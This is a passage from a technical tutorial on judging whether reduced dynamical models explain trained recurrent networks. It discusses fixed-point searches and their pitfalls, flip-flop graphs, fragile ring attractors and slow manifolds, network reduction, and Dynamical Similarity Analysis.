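1. Fix the input. Set pulses and noise to zero, but keep constant cues on.
2. Minimise q from many starting states, usually ones the network visits during the task. Sussillo and Barak used 600 for the flip-flop, while *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 for networks that classify text.
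3. Keep the results whose q is below a threshold, and merge any that are nearly identical.
4. Count the unstable directions from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. In discrete time, an eigenvalue is unstable if its absolute value exceeds 1. A continuous eigenvalue λ corresponds to e^(λΔt) for a step of length Δt.
5. Start the system close to each unstable point, record which fixed point it reaches, and draw the result as a graph. To include the effect of inputs, apply the task's pulses at each stable point as well.

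### Missed points and false ones

The list of 26 fixed points is incomplete, because the flip-flop network must have an odd number of them. With the input off, the network's equation has no constant term, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so x = 0 is a fixed point and every other fixed point x has a partner at −x.

The Poincaré–Hopf theorem gives a more general check. Suppose the flow points inwards everywhere on some large sphere, as it does for this network, and no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue. Then the fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The three-variable model satisfies this, since (8 + 6) − (12 + 1) = 1. The fixed points found for the network give (8 + 2) − 16 = −6, so the search missed at least seven. In discrete time, the check counts only real eigenvalues greater than 1, instead of all unstable directions.

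The missing points may lie far from the task trajectories, where the search began, and may not affect the task. But the totals of 26 and 27 are not evidence for or against a match. Starting the search from visited states can work particularly poorly in chaotic networks. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated that the fixed points of a standard chaotic model lie in a different shell of state space from its activity.

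One can find the fixed points of a network of piecewise-linear units exactly by solving a linear equation in each linear region. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses this method to find all 17 fixed points of one low-rank network. An approximate search with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some of them.

A search can also return points that are not fixed. Sussillo and Barak give the example

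x₁' = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a), x₂' = x₁ − x₂.

The system has two fixed points when a is negative. They merge at a = 0 and vanish when a is positive, but q, half the squared speed, keeps a local minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), called a ghost. Both velocity components there are −a/2, so q = a²/4. If a search accepts any minimum with q below 10⁻⁸, it counts the ghost as a fixed point for any positive a below 0.0002. A trajectory takes about 2π/√a time units to drift past the ghost, or about 440 units at a = 0.0002. With a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the search can accept a ghost that the state drifts past in about 30 units.

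As with the memory near a bifurcation in the previous section, the difference between a ghost and a real fixed point shows only in a long enough task. Continuing the minimisation distinguishes them directly, because q falls towards the limit of numerical precision at a fixed point but levels off at a ghost.

Published thresholds vary widely. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* accepts only points with q below 10⁻¹⁰, while Qian and Pehlevan report points with q from 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ to allow for tasks with different time scales. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because some studies omit the factor ½ and some measure the change over one simulation step instead of the velocity. For a small step of length Δt, the step version of q is about Δt² times the velocity version, so at Δt = 0.1, a threshold of 10⁻⁸ on the step version is equivalent to 10⁻⁶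 on the velocity version.

Noise can also move the fixed points of a network's average dynamics. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) searches separately for the noise-free fixed points and the shifted ones, using a different cost function and a much looser threshold for the shifted ones. If the original network operates with noise, the search for fixed points should use the same noise conditions in both the network and the reduced model.

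### The evidence for a shared graph

The idea that networks share a fixed-point structure even when their activity looks different comes largely from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained networks to perform the flip-flop task, produce sine waves and add up a cued input. For each task, they trained every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four regularisation strengths from 30 random seeds. This gave 2,880 networks per task, although one combination failed to learn the sine waves.

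They compared the networks' activity with SVCCA, a method that keeps the main directions of variation in each network and finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best between networks. To compare the dynamics on the flip-flop task, they built a graph for each network by starting the network 100 times near each fixed point and recording the fraction of runs that reached each of the other fixed points. They then sorted the points by the network's output and took the Euclidean distance between the matrices of fractions.

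SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, but the flip-flop graphs were very similar across both. SVCCA also did not reliably show whether a network had learned its task. On the cued-input task, trained and untrained networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) were, by this measure, more similar to each other on average than to tanh networks.

The evidence for a shared graph excludes the networks most likely to have a different structure. The method requires equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks whose number differed from the most common one (less than 10% of the population). On the cued-input task, where the fixed points approximate a line, the graphs also grouped by activation function.

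Estimating transition probabilities from a finite number of runs adds to the distance between graphs, even when both come from the same model. In the 27-point model, a random push from an edge saddle leads to each end of the edge with probability 1/2, from a face centre to each of the face's four corners with probability 1/4, and from the cube's centre to each corner with probability 1/8. Two graphs of this model, each estimated from 100 runs per point, will be about 0.48 apart. Connecting one edge saddle to a wrong corner raises the expected distance only to about 0.85. Measuring the distance between repeated graphs of the original network therefore provides a baseline for interpreting its distance from a reduced model.

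Sorting by output can also cause a false mismatch. Two saddles with nearly the same first output may swap places in the list after a tiny change, which rearranges the matrix. Pairing each point with the nearest one in the other system avoids this.

Later work found less uniformity on other tasks. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) reports that the number of fixed and slow points in sentence-classifying networks depends on the architecture, the number of units and the size of the word representation. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* finds that networks trained on the same task differ less in their dynamics when the task is more complex or the networks are larger.

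### Flip-flop networks without stable corners

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), whose oscillating solutions to a cued-input task appeared in the first section, pose a stronger challenge to a universal graph. Their method, Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation, trains one network normally, then penalizes a second, as described earlier, according to how well its activity linearly predicts the first network's. It penalizes a third for predicting either of the first two. Before computing the penalty, the method removes the part of the activity that drives the outputs, because all successful networks must share it.

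The direction of prediction matters because, if the penalty were on predicting the second network from the first, the second could keep the usual solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest with irrelevant activity. This would make the score low without changing the mechanism.

On the flip-flop task, the ordinary network learned the cube of stable fixed points. The first penalised network had two groups of unstable points around which the activity oscillated, apparently with saddles between them, and no stable fixed point at any of the eight output states. The second penalised network had a fixed point at each corner, but these points were unstable, and the unstable directions of its saddles often did not line up with the cube's edges. Comparing only the number and position of the corner points would have wrongly matched this network to the ordinary one, but comparing the Jacobian eigenvalues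 reveals the difference in stability. DSA also separated the penalised networks from the ordinary ones.

The penalised networks' outputs were slightly less accurate, so their solutions are not perfect substitutes. The task's timing may have made these solutions easier to find, because it did not require indefinite memory. Each channel had a 10% chance of a pulse at every step, so a network had to hold a bit for only ten steps on average, and for more than 44 steps only about 1% of the time. A reduced model with eight stable states is a reasonable first guess for an ordinary flip-flop network, but one still has to check that those states are stable in the network itself.

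### Reducing an almost-linear network

So far, the reduced model and the original network have come from separate sources. Tamura and Tanaka's *From Redundancy to Minimality*, from October 2026, uses the fixed points of a trained network to decide how to simplify it. The method applies to almost-linear recurrent networks, in which only P of the units apply a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. The update rule is

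zₜ = Azₜ₋₁ + Wφ(zₜ₋₁) + h,

where φ applies the ReLU to those P units and leaves the others unchanged.

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and each on–off pattern defines a region of state space. Inside a region the update is exactly linear apart from a constant: zₜ = Fzₜ₋₁ + h, where the matrix F depends on the region. A fixed point must satisfy

(I − F)z = h.

If I − F is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution. The solution is a fixed point of the network only if it lies inside the region for which F was computed. Otherwise, the region has no fixed point, and trajectories only pass through it.

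Each region therefore contains at most one fixed point, so a network with Q fixed points needs at least Q such regions. The proof assumes that the fixed points are isolated and don't lie on a boundary between regions. If we count only the regions that a trajectory visits, the proof also assumes that the trajectory visits each fixed point's region. Since P ReLUs have at most 2^P on–off patterns, P must be at least log₂Q, rounded up. Reproducing all 27 fixed points of the ideal three-bit flip-flop therefore requires at least five ReLUs.

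A one-variable memory shows why merging the wrong regions is harmful. The map

F(z) = −1 + 2 ReLU(z + ½) − 2 ReLU(z − ½)

equals −1 on the left, 2z in the middle and 1 on the right. It has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, one in each region, and the outer two store a bit. Replacing the second ReLU with a linear function merges the middle and right regions. The map is then −2z for z below −½ and 1 everywhere else, so its only fixed point is 1 and the stored bit is lost. Adjusting the weights cannot restore all three fixed points, because only two regions remain.

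Tamura and Tanaka therefore reduce a network as follows:

1. Train a large network with ten ReLUs, record which regions it visits and in what order, and compute its fixed points.
2. Make one ReLU linear. Regions that differed only in whether that unit was on or off now merge.
3. Reject the change if it merges two regions with different fixed points. Otherwise, continue with another ReLU.
4. Select some of the smallest graphs. For each one, retrain the large network while gradually making the chosen ReLUs linear, and guide it towards the large network's states and on–off patterns.

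Ten ReLUs allow only 1,024 choices of units, so Tamura and Tanaka could test them all in a fraction of a second.

They compared this procedure with training small networks directly, using 30 random seeds for each. For the chaotic Chua and Dadras systems, a network counted as a success if it had the right number of fixed points in visited regions and the smallest number of visited regions seen in the experiments. For the flip-flops, it needed exactly the right number of stable points, each close to its corner.

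| Task | Target fixed points | Success, direct training | Success, reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-scroll Chua | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Four-scroll Chua | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Five-scroll Chua | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Two-bit flip-flop | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| Three-bit flip-flop | 27 | 29% | 78% |

The choice of ReLUs mattered as well as their number. When Tamura and Tanaka retrained flip-flop networks without guidance from the large network, the selected reductions recovered the memory states in 92% of two-bit runs and 97% of three-bit runs. With the same number of ReLUs but a different choice of units, the rates were 45% and 23%.

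Tamura and Tanaka warn that a reduced graph is only a candidate, because a network with that graph may not be able to reproduce the dynamics, and retraining may add or remove regions. The low success rates for the five-scroll Chua and Dadras systems show that candidates can fail often. Regions without fixed points may also be needed to guide trajectories, since the smallest successful Dadras models visited six regions although the system has only five fixed points.

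A model can have the right number of fixed points but have some of them in the wrong places. On average, the retrained three-scroll Chua models had 99% of the target fixed points in approximately the right places, but the Dadras models had only 22%. Large networks trained directly on the Dadras system nearly always had the right number of fixed points, yet only about 60% of the target points had a match nearby.

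In the flip-flop tasks, successful reduced networks had all the memory states near the right corners, and 55% of the ideal saddles for two bits and 41% for three. The large networks they came from had only 37% and 28%. Tamura and Tanaka treat this as an improvement, and it is one if the goal is to reproduce the ideal cube. If the goal is to explain the large network, however, the extra saddles are errors because the original lacks them. A reduced network's fixed points should therefore be compared with those of the network it came from, not with those of an ideal solution.

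### Different dynamics with the same graph

Suppose a search finds every fixed point and the two graphs are identical. The systems may still respond differently to inputs. Consider again the one-variable decision model

x' = (1 − x²)(x − c), with −1 < c < 1.

Small random pushes from the unstable point at c lead to −1 and 1 equally often, so the graph is the same for every c. But a sudden pulse from −1 must be larger than 1 + c to flip the state. With c = 0, a pulse of 1.2 is enough, but with c = 0.8, the pulse must exceed 1.8. From 1, the system with c = 0.8 flips after a pulse of just over 0.2, so noise can easily erase the memory stored there. One can detect this false match by measuring the smallest pulse that flips each bit from each stored state, in both the network and the reduced model.

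The graph also omits timing. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by ten makes the system settle ten times faster without changing the graph. Comparing the Jacobian eigenvalues would reveal this difference, but not every difference in transient behaviour. For example, in the two-variable network from the first section, the coupling b changes neither the fixed point nor its eigenvalues. But if x crossing 0.5 triggers an output, starting at (0, 1) triggers it when b = 4.9 and not when b = 0.

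False mismatches occur when the graphs differ in ways that don't affect the behaviour one wants to explain. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. They found one fixed point, in the middle of the oscillation, for 47 of the frequencies, and a second one outside the oscillation for the four slowest. A reduced oscillator with a single fixed point would not match the network's fixed-point count at those four frequencies, but could still describe the oscillation correctly. Before rejecting such a model, one should start the network near the extra point and check whether any trajectory from the task comes close enough for the point to affect it.

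## Memory rings and line attractors: different fixed points, nearly the same behaviour

A flip-flop network stores one of a few patterns, so it needs only a few stable fixed points. Other tasks require a network to store a continuous value, such as the direction of a target. The usual reduced model for these tasks is a continuous attractor, a line or ring made entirely of fixed points. The state can rest anywhere on the attractor, and its position there encodes the stored value. Trained networks almost never contain an exact continuous attractor, but many behave as if they did for the length of a trial. The network and the model can therefore behave almost identically even though their fixed points are completely different.

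### Why an exact continuous attractor is fragile

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, require two things of a continuous attractor: every state on it is a fixed point, and nearby states fall back onto it. The Jacobian therefore has a zero eigenvalue for each direction along the attractor, and eigenvalues with negative real parts for the other directions. Their simplest example is a pair of units that inhibit each other:

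x₁' = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊
x₂' = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

Here [·]₊ is the ReLU function from the previous section. Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither unit negative is a fixed point, so the network can store a number as the difference between the two units. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line and −2 across it.

Now give each unit a weak connection to itself, of strength δ, which adds δx₁ inside the first bracket and δx₂ inside the second. While both brackets are positive, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ follow

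s' = 2 − (2 − δ)s
d' = δd.

The sum still settles quickly at about 1, but the difference stays constant only if δ is exactly zero. If δ is negative, every stored difference decays to zero, and the network has a single, stable fixed point. If δ is positive, differences grow until one unit falls silent. The network then has a stable fixed point at each end of the line and an unstable one in the middle. Ságodi and colleagues show that random changes to all four weights lead to one fixed point with probability 3/4 and to three with probability 1/4, so the probability that the line survives as a continuum is zero.

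A short test barely distinguishes these cases. If the difference d starts at 0.5, then after 10 time units it is 0.55 with δ = 0.01, 0.45 with δ = −0.01 and still 0.5 with δ = 0. After 500 units, d has reached the end of the line, near 1, with δ = 0.01 and has decayed to 0.003 with δ = −0.01.

Rings break in the same way. Ságodi and colleagues took a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of heading, whose fixed points form a hexagon, and added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights. The hexagon collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. The number depended on the direction of the weight change and stayed the same over a range of sizes. Some other ring models form a continuous ring of fixed points only with infinitely many units, so any finite version has isolated fixed points even before its weights are changed.

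The fixed points of a broken ring no longer correspond one to one with those of the ideal ring, so the ideal ring is the wrong reduced model under every relation in the first section's table.

### The slow ring that remains

Ságodi and colleagues argue that the broken ring is still close to the ideal one in the ways that matter for memory. They write the perturbed system in terms of the position y along the attractor and the remaining coordinates z:

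y' = εg(y, z, ε)
z' = h(y, z, ε)

The number ε is the size of the perturbation. At ε = 0, y never changes, and z falls onto the attractor. The argument then has three steps:

1. The attractor survives as an invariant manifold. A theorem that Neil Fenichel published in 1971 guarantees this if the attractor is bounded, the attraction towards it is uniformly faster than any motion along it, and the perturbation and its derivatives are small enough. The new manifold has the same shape as the old one, lies within a distance of order ε from it, and still attracts nearby states.
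2. Motion along the surviving manifold is slow, because its speed is proportional to ε.
3. A state that moves at a speed of at most v can travel no farther than vt in time t. The average memory error, measured as distance from the starting state, is therefore at most vt.

Conversely, if a network has an attracting slow ring with maximum speed v, adding a perturbation no larger than v can cancel the flow along the ring and make every state on it a fixed point. The maximum speed therefore measures how far the network is from having an ideal ring.

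The error bound alone is weak evidence for a ring, since any sufficiently slow system satisfies it. For example, a set of independent units that each decay very slowly also holds a value for a few seconds, without an attracting ring. Pushing the state off the supposed ring distinguishes the two cases. The state returns quickly if there is a slow attracting ring, whereas in the slowly decaying units the disturbance lasts as long as the memory.

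### The same drift speed over 2 and 2,000 seconds

Suppose the remembered angle θ drifts at no more than 0.001 radians per second. After a 2-second delay, the error is at most 0.002 radians, or 0.11°. After 2,000 seconds, it is at most 2 radians, or 115°. The fixed points determine how much of that error occurs. The table compares an ideal ring with three others that have the same maximum speed.

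| Flow along the ring | Fixed points on the ring | Largest error after 2 s | Largest error after 2,000 s | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ' = 0 | all states | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| θ' = 0.001 | none | 0.11° | 115° | 180° |
| θ' = −0.001 sin θ | 1 stable, 1 unstable | 0.11° | 99° | 180° |
| θ' = −0.001 sin 8θ | 8 stable, 8 unstable | 0.11° | 22.5° | 22.5° |

In a 2-second task, the four rings store the same angle to within about a tenth of a degree. By the end of a 2,000-second task, the second and third have lost most of the memory, and the fourth has rounded each angle to the nearest of eight values.

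We can multiply the network's maximum drift speed by the length of the delay and compare the result with the error that the task tolerates. The flow scores from the second section do not help here, because an ideal ring predicts no motion along the ring. Its normalised squared error there is therefore exactly 1 however slowly the network drifts, and the cosine is undefined.

Comparing eigenvalues can also mislead. Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, analyses rings with a flow θ' = εω(θ). If ω has a stable zero, nearby angles converge on it exponentially. If ω has no zero, the angle circulates indefinitely and the error at first grows in proportion to εt. Neighbouring angles then neither converge nor separate in the long run, so their long-run rate of separation, the Lyapunov exponent, is zero, as on an ideal ring. A comparison based on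 this exponent would therefore not distinguish the first two rings in the table, although one keeps the memory and the other loses it.

### What trained networks do

Ságodi and colleagues tested their account on two tasks. In one, a network receives a target on a circle as input and must output its direction after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. In the other, it receives an angular velocity for 256 steps and must track the resulting heading. They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and size, usually with 64, 128 or 256 units, and added noise to the networks' activity during training.

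To find the slow ring, they ran each trained network without noise for 16 times the length of the task and kept the parts of each trajectory that were slower than a thousandth of its top speed. They fitted a closed curve to these states and located fixed points where the flow along the curve changed direction. The speed cut-off is arbitrary, as in searches for slow points, but here it only locates the curve. The Jacobians along the curve provide a separate check. In the example networks, one eigenvalue stays near zero, clearly separated from the rest.

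Most solutions were rings of alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of points varied widely between networks. A less common solution was a slow torus, on which the activity keeps oscillating while the remembered angle hardly changes. An ideal ring can summarise the remembered angle in such a network, but not the activity of the units.

For the heading task, Ságodi and colleagues compared each network's fixed points with its errors, leaving out networks that had not learned the task well. At the trained length of 256 steps, the average error stayed below the bound set by the maximum speed along the ring. In the long run, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Evenly spaced points would give this result, because the average final error with n stable points is 90°/n. That is 90° for one stable point, which is no better than guessing, and about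 11° for eight. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could therefore have very different errors after longer delays.

A later comparison also found that test error did not depend on fixed-point structure. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares trained networks in which a pool of inhibitory units divides the input to the other units with control networks in which inhibition subtracts. On the heading task, every subtractive network had a ring broken into stable points and saddles. The divisive networks more often had limit cycles and "marginal" fixed points, whose eigenvalues along the ring are close to the boundary of stability. The subtractive networks nevertheless had similar or slightly lower test errors.

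Gu and colleagues often found more saddles than stable points in the divisive networks. Stable and unstable points must alternate along a ring, so the surplus suggests that the search missed some stable points, classed some as marginal, or counted saddles off the ring. A numerical search cannot show that an eigenvalue lies exactly on the stability boundary, so a point classed as marginal may be very weakly stable. Fixed-point counts are therefore least reliable for the flattest rings, where they also matter least during a trial.

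### Small changes in the weights can cause fast drift

Fenichel's theorem covers "sufficiently small" perturbations but gives no bound for a particular network. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks to hold a heading, using heading-circuit wiring reconstructed from four flies. The trained networks were almost ideal rings, with errors of 0.3–1.6° after 40 steps. When they scaled all the weights up or down by 1%, the error rose to 10–28°, equivalent to a steady drift of 0.26–0.70° per step. A slow ring may well have survived the change, but the drift along it was too fast for the task.

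Training with noise made the networks less precise but more tolerant of weight changes. At a medium noise level, the median error with the original weights rose from 0.6° to 11.7°, while the error after a 5% reduction in all weights fell from 67° to 25°.

Changes of equal size can have very different effects. In Mo's analysis, each step of an ideal memory leaves the stored value unchanged and shrinks disturbances in other directions to at most a fraction ρ of their size. A change of size a that acts directly on the memory direction alters the memory's growth or decay per step by up to about a. If the change only couples the memory to the shrinking directions, with strength c, and couples them back to the memory, with strength b, the effect is at most about bc/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and b = c = 0.01, this limit is 0.0002, one-fiftieth of the limit for a direct change of size 0.01. Consistent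 with this analysis, the effect in Mo's experiments grew in proportion to the size of direct changes but to the square of the size of indirect ones.

This matters for reduced models that approximate the network's weight matrix, such as low-rank networks. A reduced model may lose the memory even if its matrix is accurate to within 1%, so one has to measure the drift in the reduced model itself.

### The Memory-Pro network

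Marraffa and colleagues draw a different lesson from the fragility of ideal rings. Their third example, after the decision network and the oscillator, is a 256-unit network that Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained on many tasks. In its Memory-Pro task, the network receives an angle, stores it while the stimulus is off, and outputs it when a fixation signal ends. Driscoll and colleagues had found slow points along a circle during the memory period and called the circle a ring attractor.

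Marraffa and colleagues fixed the inputs at their memory-period values and found a stable fixed point and one with two unstable directions. They then fitted the two-dimensional spectral submanifold attached to the unstable point, using cubic polynomials for the surface and the flow. The fit was reasonably good, with a manifold fitting error of about 0.01 and a normalised trajectory error of about 0.1.

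Solving for the zeros of the reduced flow revealed another unstable point, a saddle with one unstable direction. Trajectories leave this saddle in two opposite directions, and both paths end at the stable point. The saddle, the stable point and the two paths between them form a closed loop, which is the supposed ring attractor. The three fixed points satisfy the Poincaré–Hopf rule from the previous section.

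Near the stable point, states approach the loop much faster than they move along it. The two leading eigenvalues there are −0.0496 and −5.0213, a ratio of about 101. The supplement assigns the slower rate to the direction across the loop, but the stated conclusion that attraction towards the loop dominates requires the slower rate to be along it. With that assignment, a disturbance off the loop halves in 0.14 time units, while the difference between two stored angles near the stable point takes 14 units to halve. Fenichel's theorem then implies that the loop persists under small changes to the network, which is why Marraffa and colleagues consider the loop a better explanation than a continuum of fixed points.

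However, this loop has only one stable point, so it cannot store an angle permanently. Every stored angle except the one exactly at the saddle eventually drifts to that point. Near it, the difference between two angles shrinks by about 9% in 2 time units and 95% in 60. An ideal ring could therefore be a good model for a 2-unit delay but a poor one for a 60-unit delay. Marraffa and colleagues do not compare these rates with the length of the task's delay or report how far the stored angle moves during it, so their analysis does not settle whether an ideal ring is adequate for a normal trial.

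The number of fixed points also needs checking in the original network. Two cubic equations in two variables have at most nine isolated solutions, so this reduced model could not have represented a ring with sixteen fixed points, eight stable and eight saddles. One should search the full network for fixed points from many starting states along the loop before concluding that it has only two there.

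### What each view allows one to claim

The two groups agree on most of the mathematics. Both expect small changes to destroy a continuum of fixed points but preserve a ring-shaped invariant manifold, as either a limit cycle or a chain of fixed points joined by trajectories. They disagree about whether to use the ideal ring as the explanation. Ságodi and colleagues consider it the right idealisation because networks with different fixed points have it in common, while Marraffa and colleagues reject it because no network subject to small changes can maintain it.

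The first view supports claims with a stated time limit. Suppose a network's maximum drift is 0.001 radians per second and the task tolerates an error of 5°, or 0.087 radians. An ideal ring is then an adequate model of the noise-free memory for delays of up to 87 seconds, provided the network also returns quickly to the ring after a push. Two networks that pass this test have the same mechanism at that time scale, even if one has 2 fixed points and the other 16, so comparing their fixed-point counts would wrongly report a mismatch. The test does not show that either network can hold an angle indefinitely.

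The network's actual fixed points are needed to predict where memories end up, how the network will perform on delays much longer than those in training, and the direction of small errors within a trial. For these purposes, the ideal ring is not equivalent to the network. On the ring θ' = −0.001 sin θ, for example, angles of 90° and −90° both move towards 0° from the start. An ideal ring predicts no such bias, so it cannot explain systematic errors, however small.

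Marraffa and colleagues examined only one network trained on short-term memory, which is too little evidence for their suggestion that the loop they found appears to be common to all such networks. The other studies found rings with many more fixed points, limit cycles and slow tori. The persistence of an attracting slow manifold does generalise, but the number of fixed points has to be measured in each network.

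Noise can hide the difference between an ideal ring and one with slow drift. If random fluctuations move the angle by a typical distance of 0.01√t radians after t seconds, they move it farther than a steady drift of 0.001 radians per second does for the first 100 seconds. With a trained network, one can switch the noise off, start from many angles and plot the drift velocity against the angle. The fastest drift determines how long the ideal ring can be used as a model, and the points where the drift changes sign are the fixed points that a model of longer delays must include.

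## Comparing fitted linear operators: memory networks and deformed rings

The comparisons so far require a network's equations, its fixed points, or a known correspondence between its states and the model's. DSA, which Ostrow and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only recorded activity. For each system, it fits a matrix that predicts the next recorded state from recent ones. It then measures how closely a rotation or reflection can turn one matrix into the other. It can therefore compare hundreds of networks automatically, or compare a network with a reduced model built in different coordinates. However, the score also depends on the recordings, the settings of the fit, and how well a numerical search finds the best rotation or reflection.

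### Turning nonlinear motion into a matrix

A trained network's step map F is nonlinear, so no matrix can advance its state exactly. The Koopman operator K instead advances functions of the state. If u is a function that assigns a number to each state, such as the activity of one unit or the square of that activity, then

(Ku)(x) = u(F(x)),

which is the value u will have one step later. K is linear even when F is not, because advancing the sum of two functions gives the same result as advancing each one and adding.

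The map x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁² is nonlinear because of the x₁² term. But x₁² follows the linear rule x₁² → 0.81x₁², so the three functions (x₁, x₂, x₁²) advance exactly by a fixed matrix with rows (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 0.81).

Most systems need infinitely many functions for an exact linear description. If a network has two stable states, no finite list of continuous functions can both follow a linear rule exactly and distinguish those states. Under a linear rule, starting values that are close together settle close together, but two neighbouring network states on opposite sides of a decision boundary end up far apart. Any matrix fitted to a flip-flop network is therefore an approximation.

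Choosing suitable functions by hand is impractical for a large network, so Ostrow and colleagues use delay embedding, which stacks the current state and several earlier ones into one long vector. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that, with enough delays, even a partial recording generally determines the full state of the system. For example, suppose one records only x(t) = cos(ωt). A value of 0 does not reveal whether the signal is rising or falling, but the last two values determine the next one:

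x(t + 1) = 2cos(ω) x(t) − x(t − 1).

The matrix for this rule has eigenvalues e^(iω) and e^(−iω), so it recovers the frequency of an oscillation from a single variable.

### The algorithm

DSA has five steps:

1. Record trajectories from both systems at equal time intervals, preferably from corresponding starting states and under the same inputs.
2. Stack p time-delayed copies of each recorded state. If the recording has n variables, the stacked vectors have np entries.
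3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the stacked data vary along each. Keep the first r directions and rescale them so that the data vary equally along all of them.
4. Use least squares to find the r × r matrix that best predicts these coordinates one step later. Let A be the matrix for the network and B the matrix for the reduced model.
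5. Find the orthogonal matrix C, a rotation or reflection, that minimises ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and its minimum is the DSA distance.

C has to appear on both sides of B because a change of coordinates applies to both the current state and the next one. If y = Cx and x advances by the matrix B, then y advances by CBC⁻¹. Multiplying only on the left would change the coordinates of the next state but not those of the current state. For example, let B = 0.9I in two dimensions, so that every state shrinks by 10% per step, and let C be a 90° rotation. Then CB describes a decaying rotation, which is a different system, while CBC⁻¹ is still 0.9I.

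Restricting C to orthogonal matrices makes the result a proper distance, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The restriction also excludes many valid changes of coordinates. Godara and colleagues prove that an orthogonal match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a conjugacy.

Ostrow and colleagues search for C by writing it as (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, where S is any matrix whose transpose is −S, and adjusting S by gradient descent. This formula produces only rotations, which is enough when r is odd, because C and −C give the same CBC⁻¹ and one of them is a rotation. When r is even, one should repeat the search with one axis reversed. Otherwise, a clockwise and an anticlockwise rotation in the plane would count as different even though a reflection matches them.

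Ostrow and colleagues also define an angular version of the score, which is the angle between A and CBC⁻¹ treated as vectors. It runs from 0 to π and ignores the size of the matrices, so it can produce a false match. For example, if A = 0.99I and B = 0.5I, the angle is zero, although the first system loses 1% of its state per step and the second loses half. The ordinary distance, 0.49√r, detects this difference, so it is safer when a model is meant to reproduce how long a network's memory lasts.

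### Comparing a network with a smaller model

A and B must be the same size to be subtracted, but the original systems can differ in size. For example, a 100-unit network and a three-variable model can both yield matrices of rank 50, as long as each recording has at least 50 stacked entries. With 75 delayed copies, a three-variable model has 225 entries, but a one-variable model has only 75, too few for a fit of rank 100.

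The stacked data can have enough entries and still vary in too few directions. If the reduced model is z' = −0.1z, every delayed copy of z is a multiple of the current one, so the data vary in only one direction. At rank 10, the other nine directions would contain only noise or rounding error, and step 3 would rescale them to the same variance as the real one.

In an earlier version of their work, Ostrow and colleagues mention another option, padding the smaller matrix with zeros. In a step matrix, a zero eigenvalue describes a component that vanishes in one step, so each slower component that the model leaves out increases the distance.

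The two-variable network from the first section shows the effect. Set its coupling b to zero, so that x decays at rate 0.1 and y at rate 5, and suppose that x and y are uncorrelated in the recordings. Recording every 0.1 time units gives the network eigenvalues of 0.990 and 0.607. The reduced model z' = −0.1z, which is exact for the slow variable x, has the eigenvalue 0.990 and a padded zero, so the distance is 0.607. With one recording per time unit, y almost vanishes between recordings, and the distance between the same network and model falls to 0.007.

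A researcher who has an encoder can avoid some of this trouble by recording the encoded activity E(x) instead of every unit. Both recordings then have the same number of variables, and the comparison covers only what the model is meant to describe. Stacking delayed copies of the signal can also reveal a faulty encoder. With b = 4.9, the encoder z = x gives a mix of two exponential decays, so its stacked data vary in two directions. The corrected encoder, z = x + y, gives a single exponential, so its stacked data vary in one direction, as the reduced model's do. In this linear example, counting the nonzero singular values is enough to identify the better encoder.

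### The flip-flop and ring tests

Ostrow and colleagues first tested whether DSA would score networks as similar even when their activity differed in shape. They trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit flip-flop task, using four architectures, two activation functions and two learning rates. They ran all the networks on the same 64 input sequences, reduced the activity to ten principal components, and fitted matrices of rank 100 with 75 delays.

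For comparison, they used Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of trajectories onto another and measures the remaining difference in shape. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, whereas DSA distances were close to zero and mixed the architectures together. A linear classifier identified a network's architecture accurately from the Procrustes distances but did little better than chance with the DSA distances.

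This result agrees with the shared fixed-point graphs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found, which Ostrow and colleagues rely on when they call the networks' dynamics equivalent. The test shows only that DSA can ignore differences in architecture, because a measure that scored every pair of systems close to zero would also have passed. DSA did separate Qian and Pehlevan's later flip-flop networks, which lack stable corners, from ordinary ones, so it can also detect differences in dynamics. Giving the 240 networks the same input sequences may also have made them look more alike, because the fitted matrices do not distinguish a network's own dynamics from its responses to pulses. InputDSA fits separate matrices for the state and the input, and *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies this variant to networks with structured recurrent connections.

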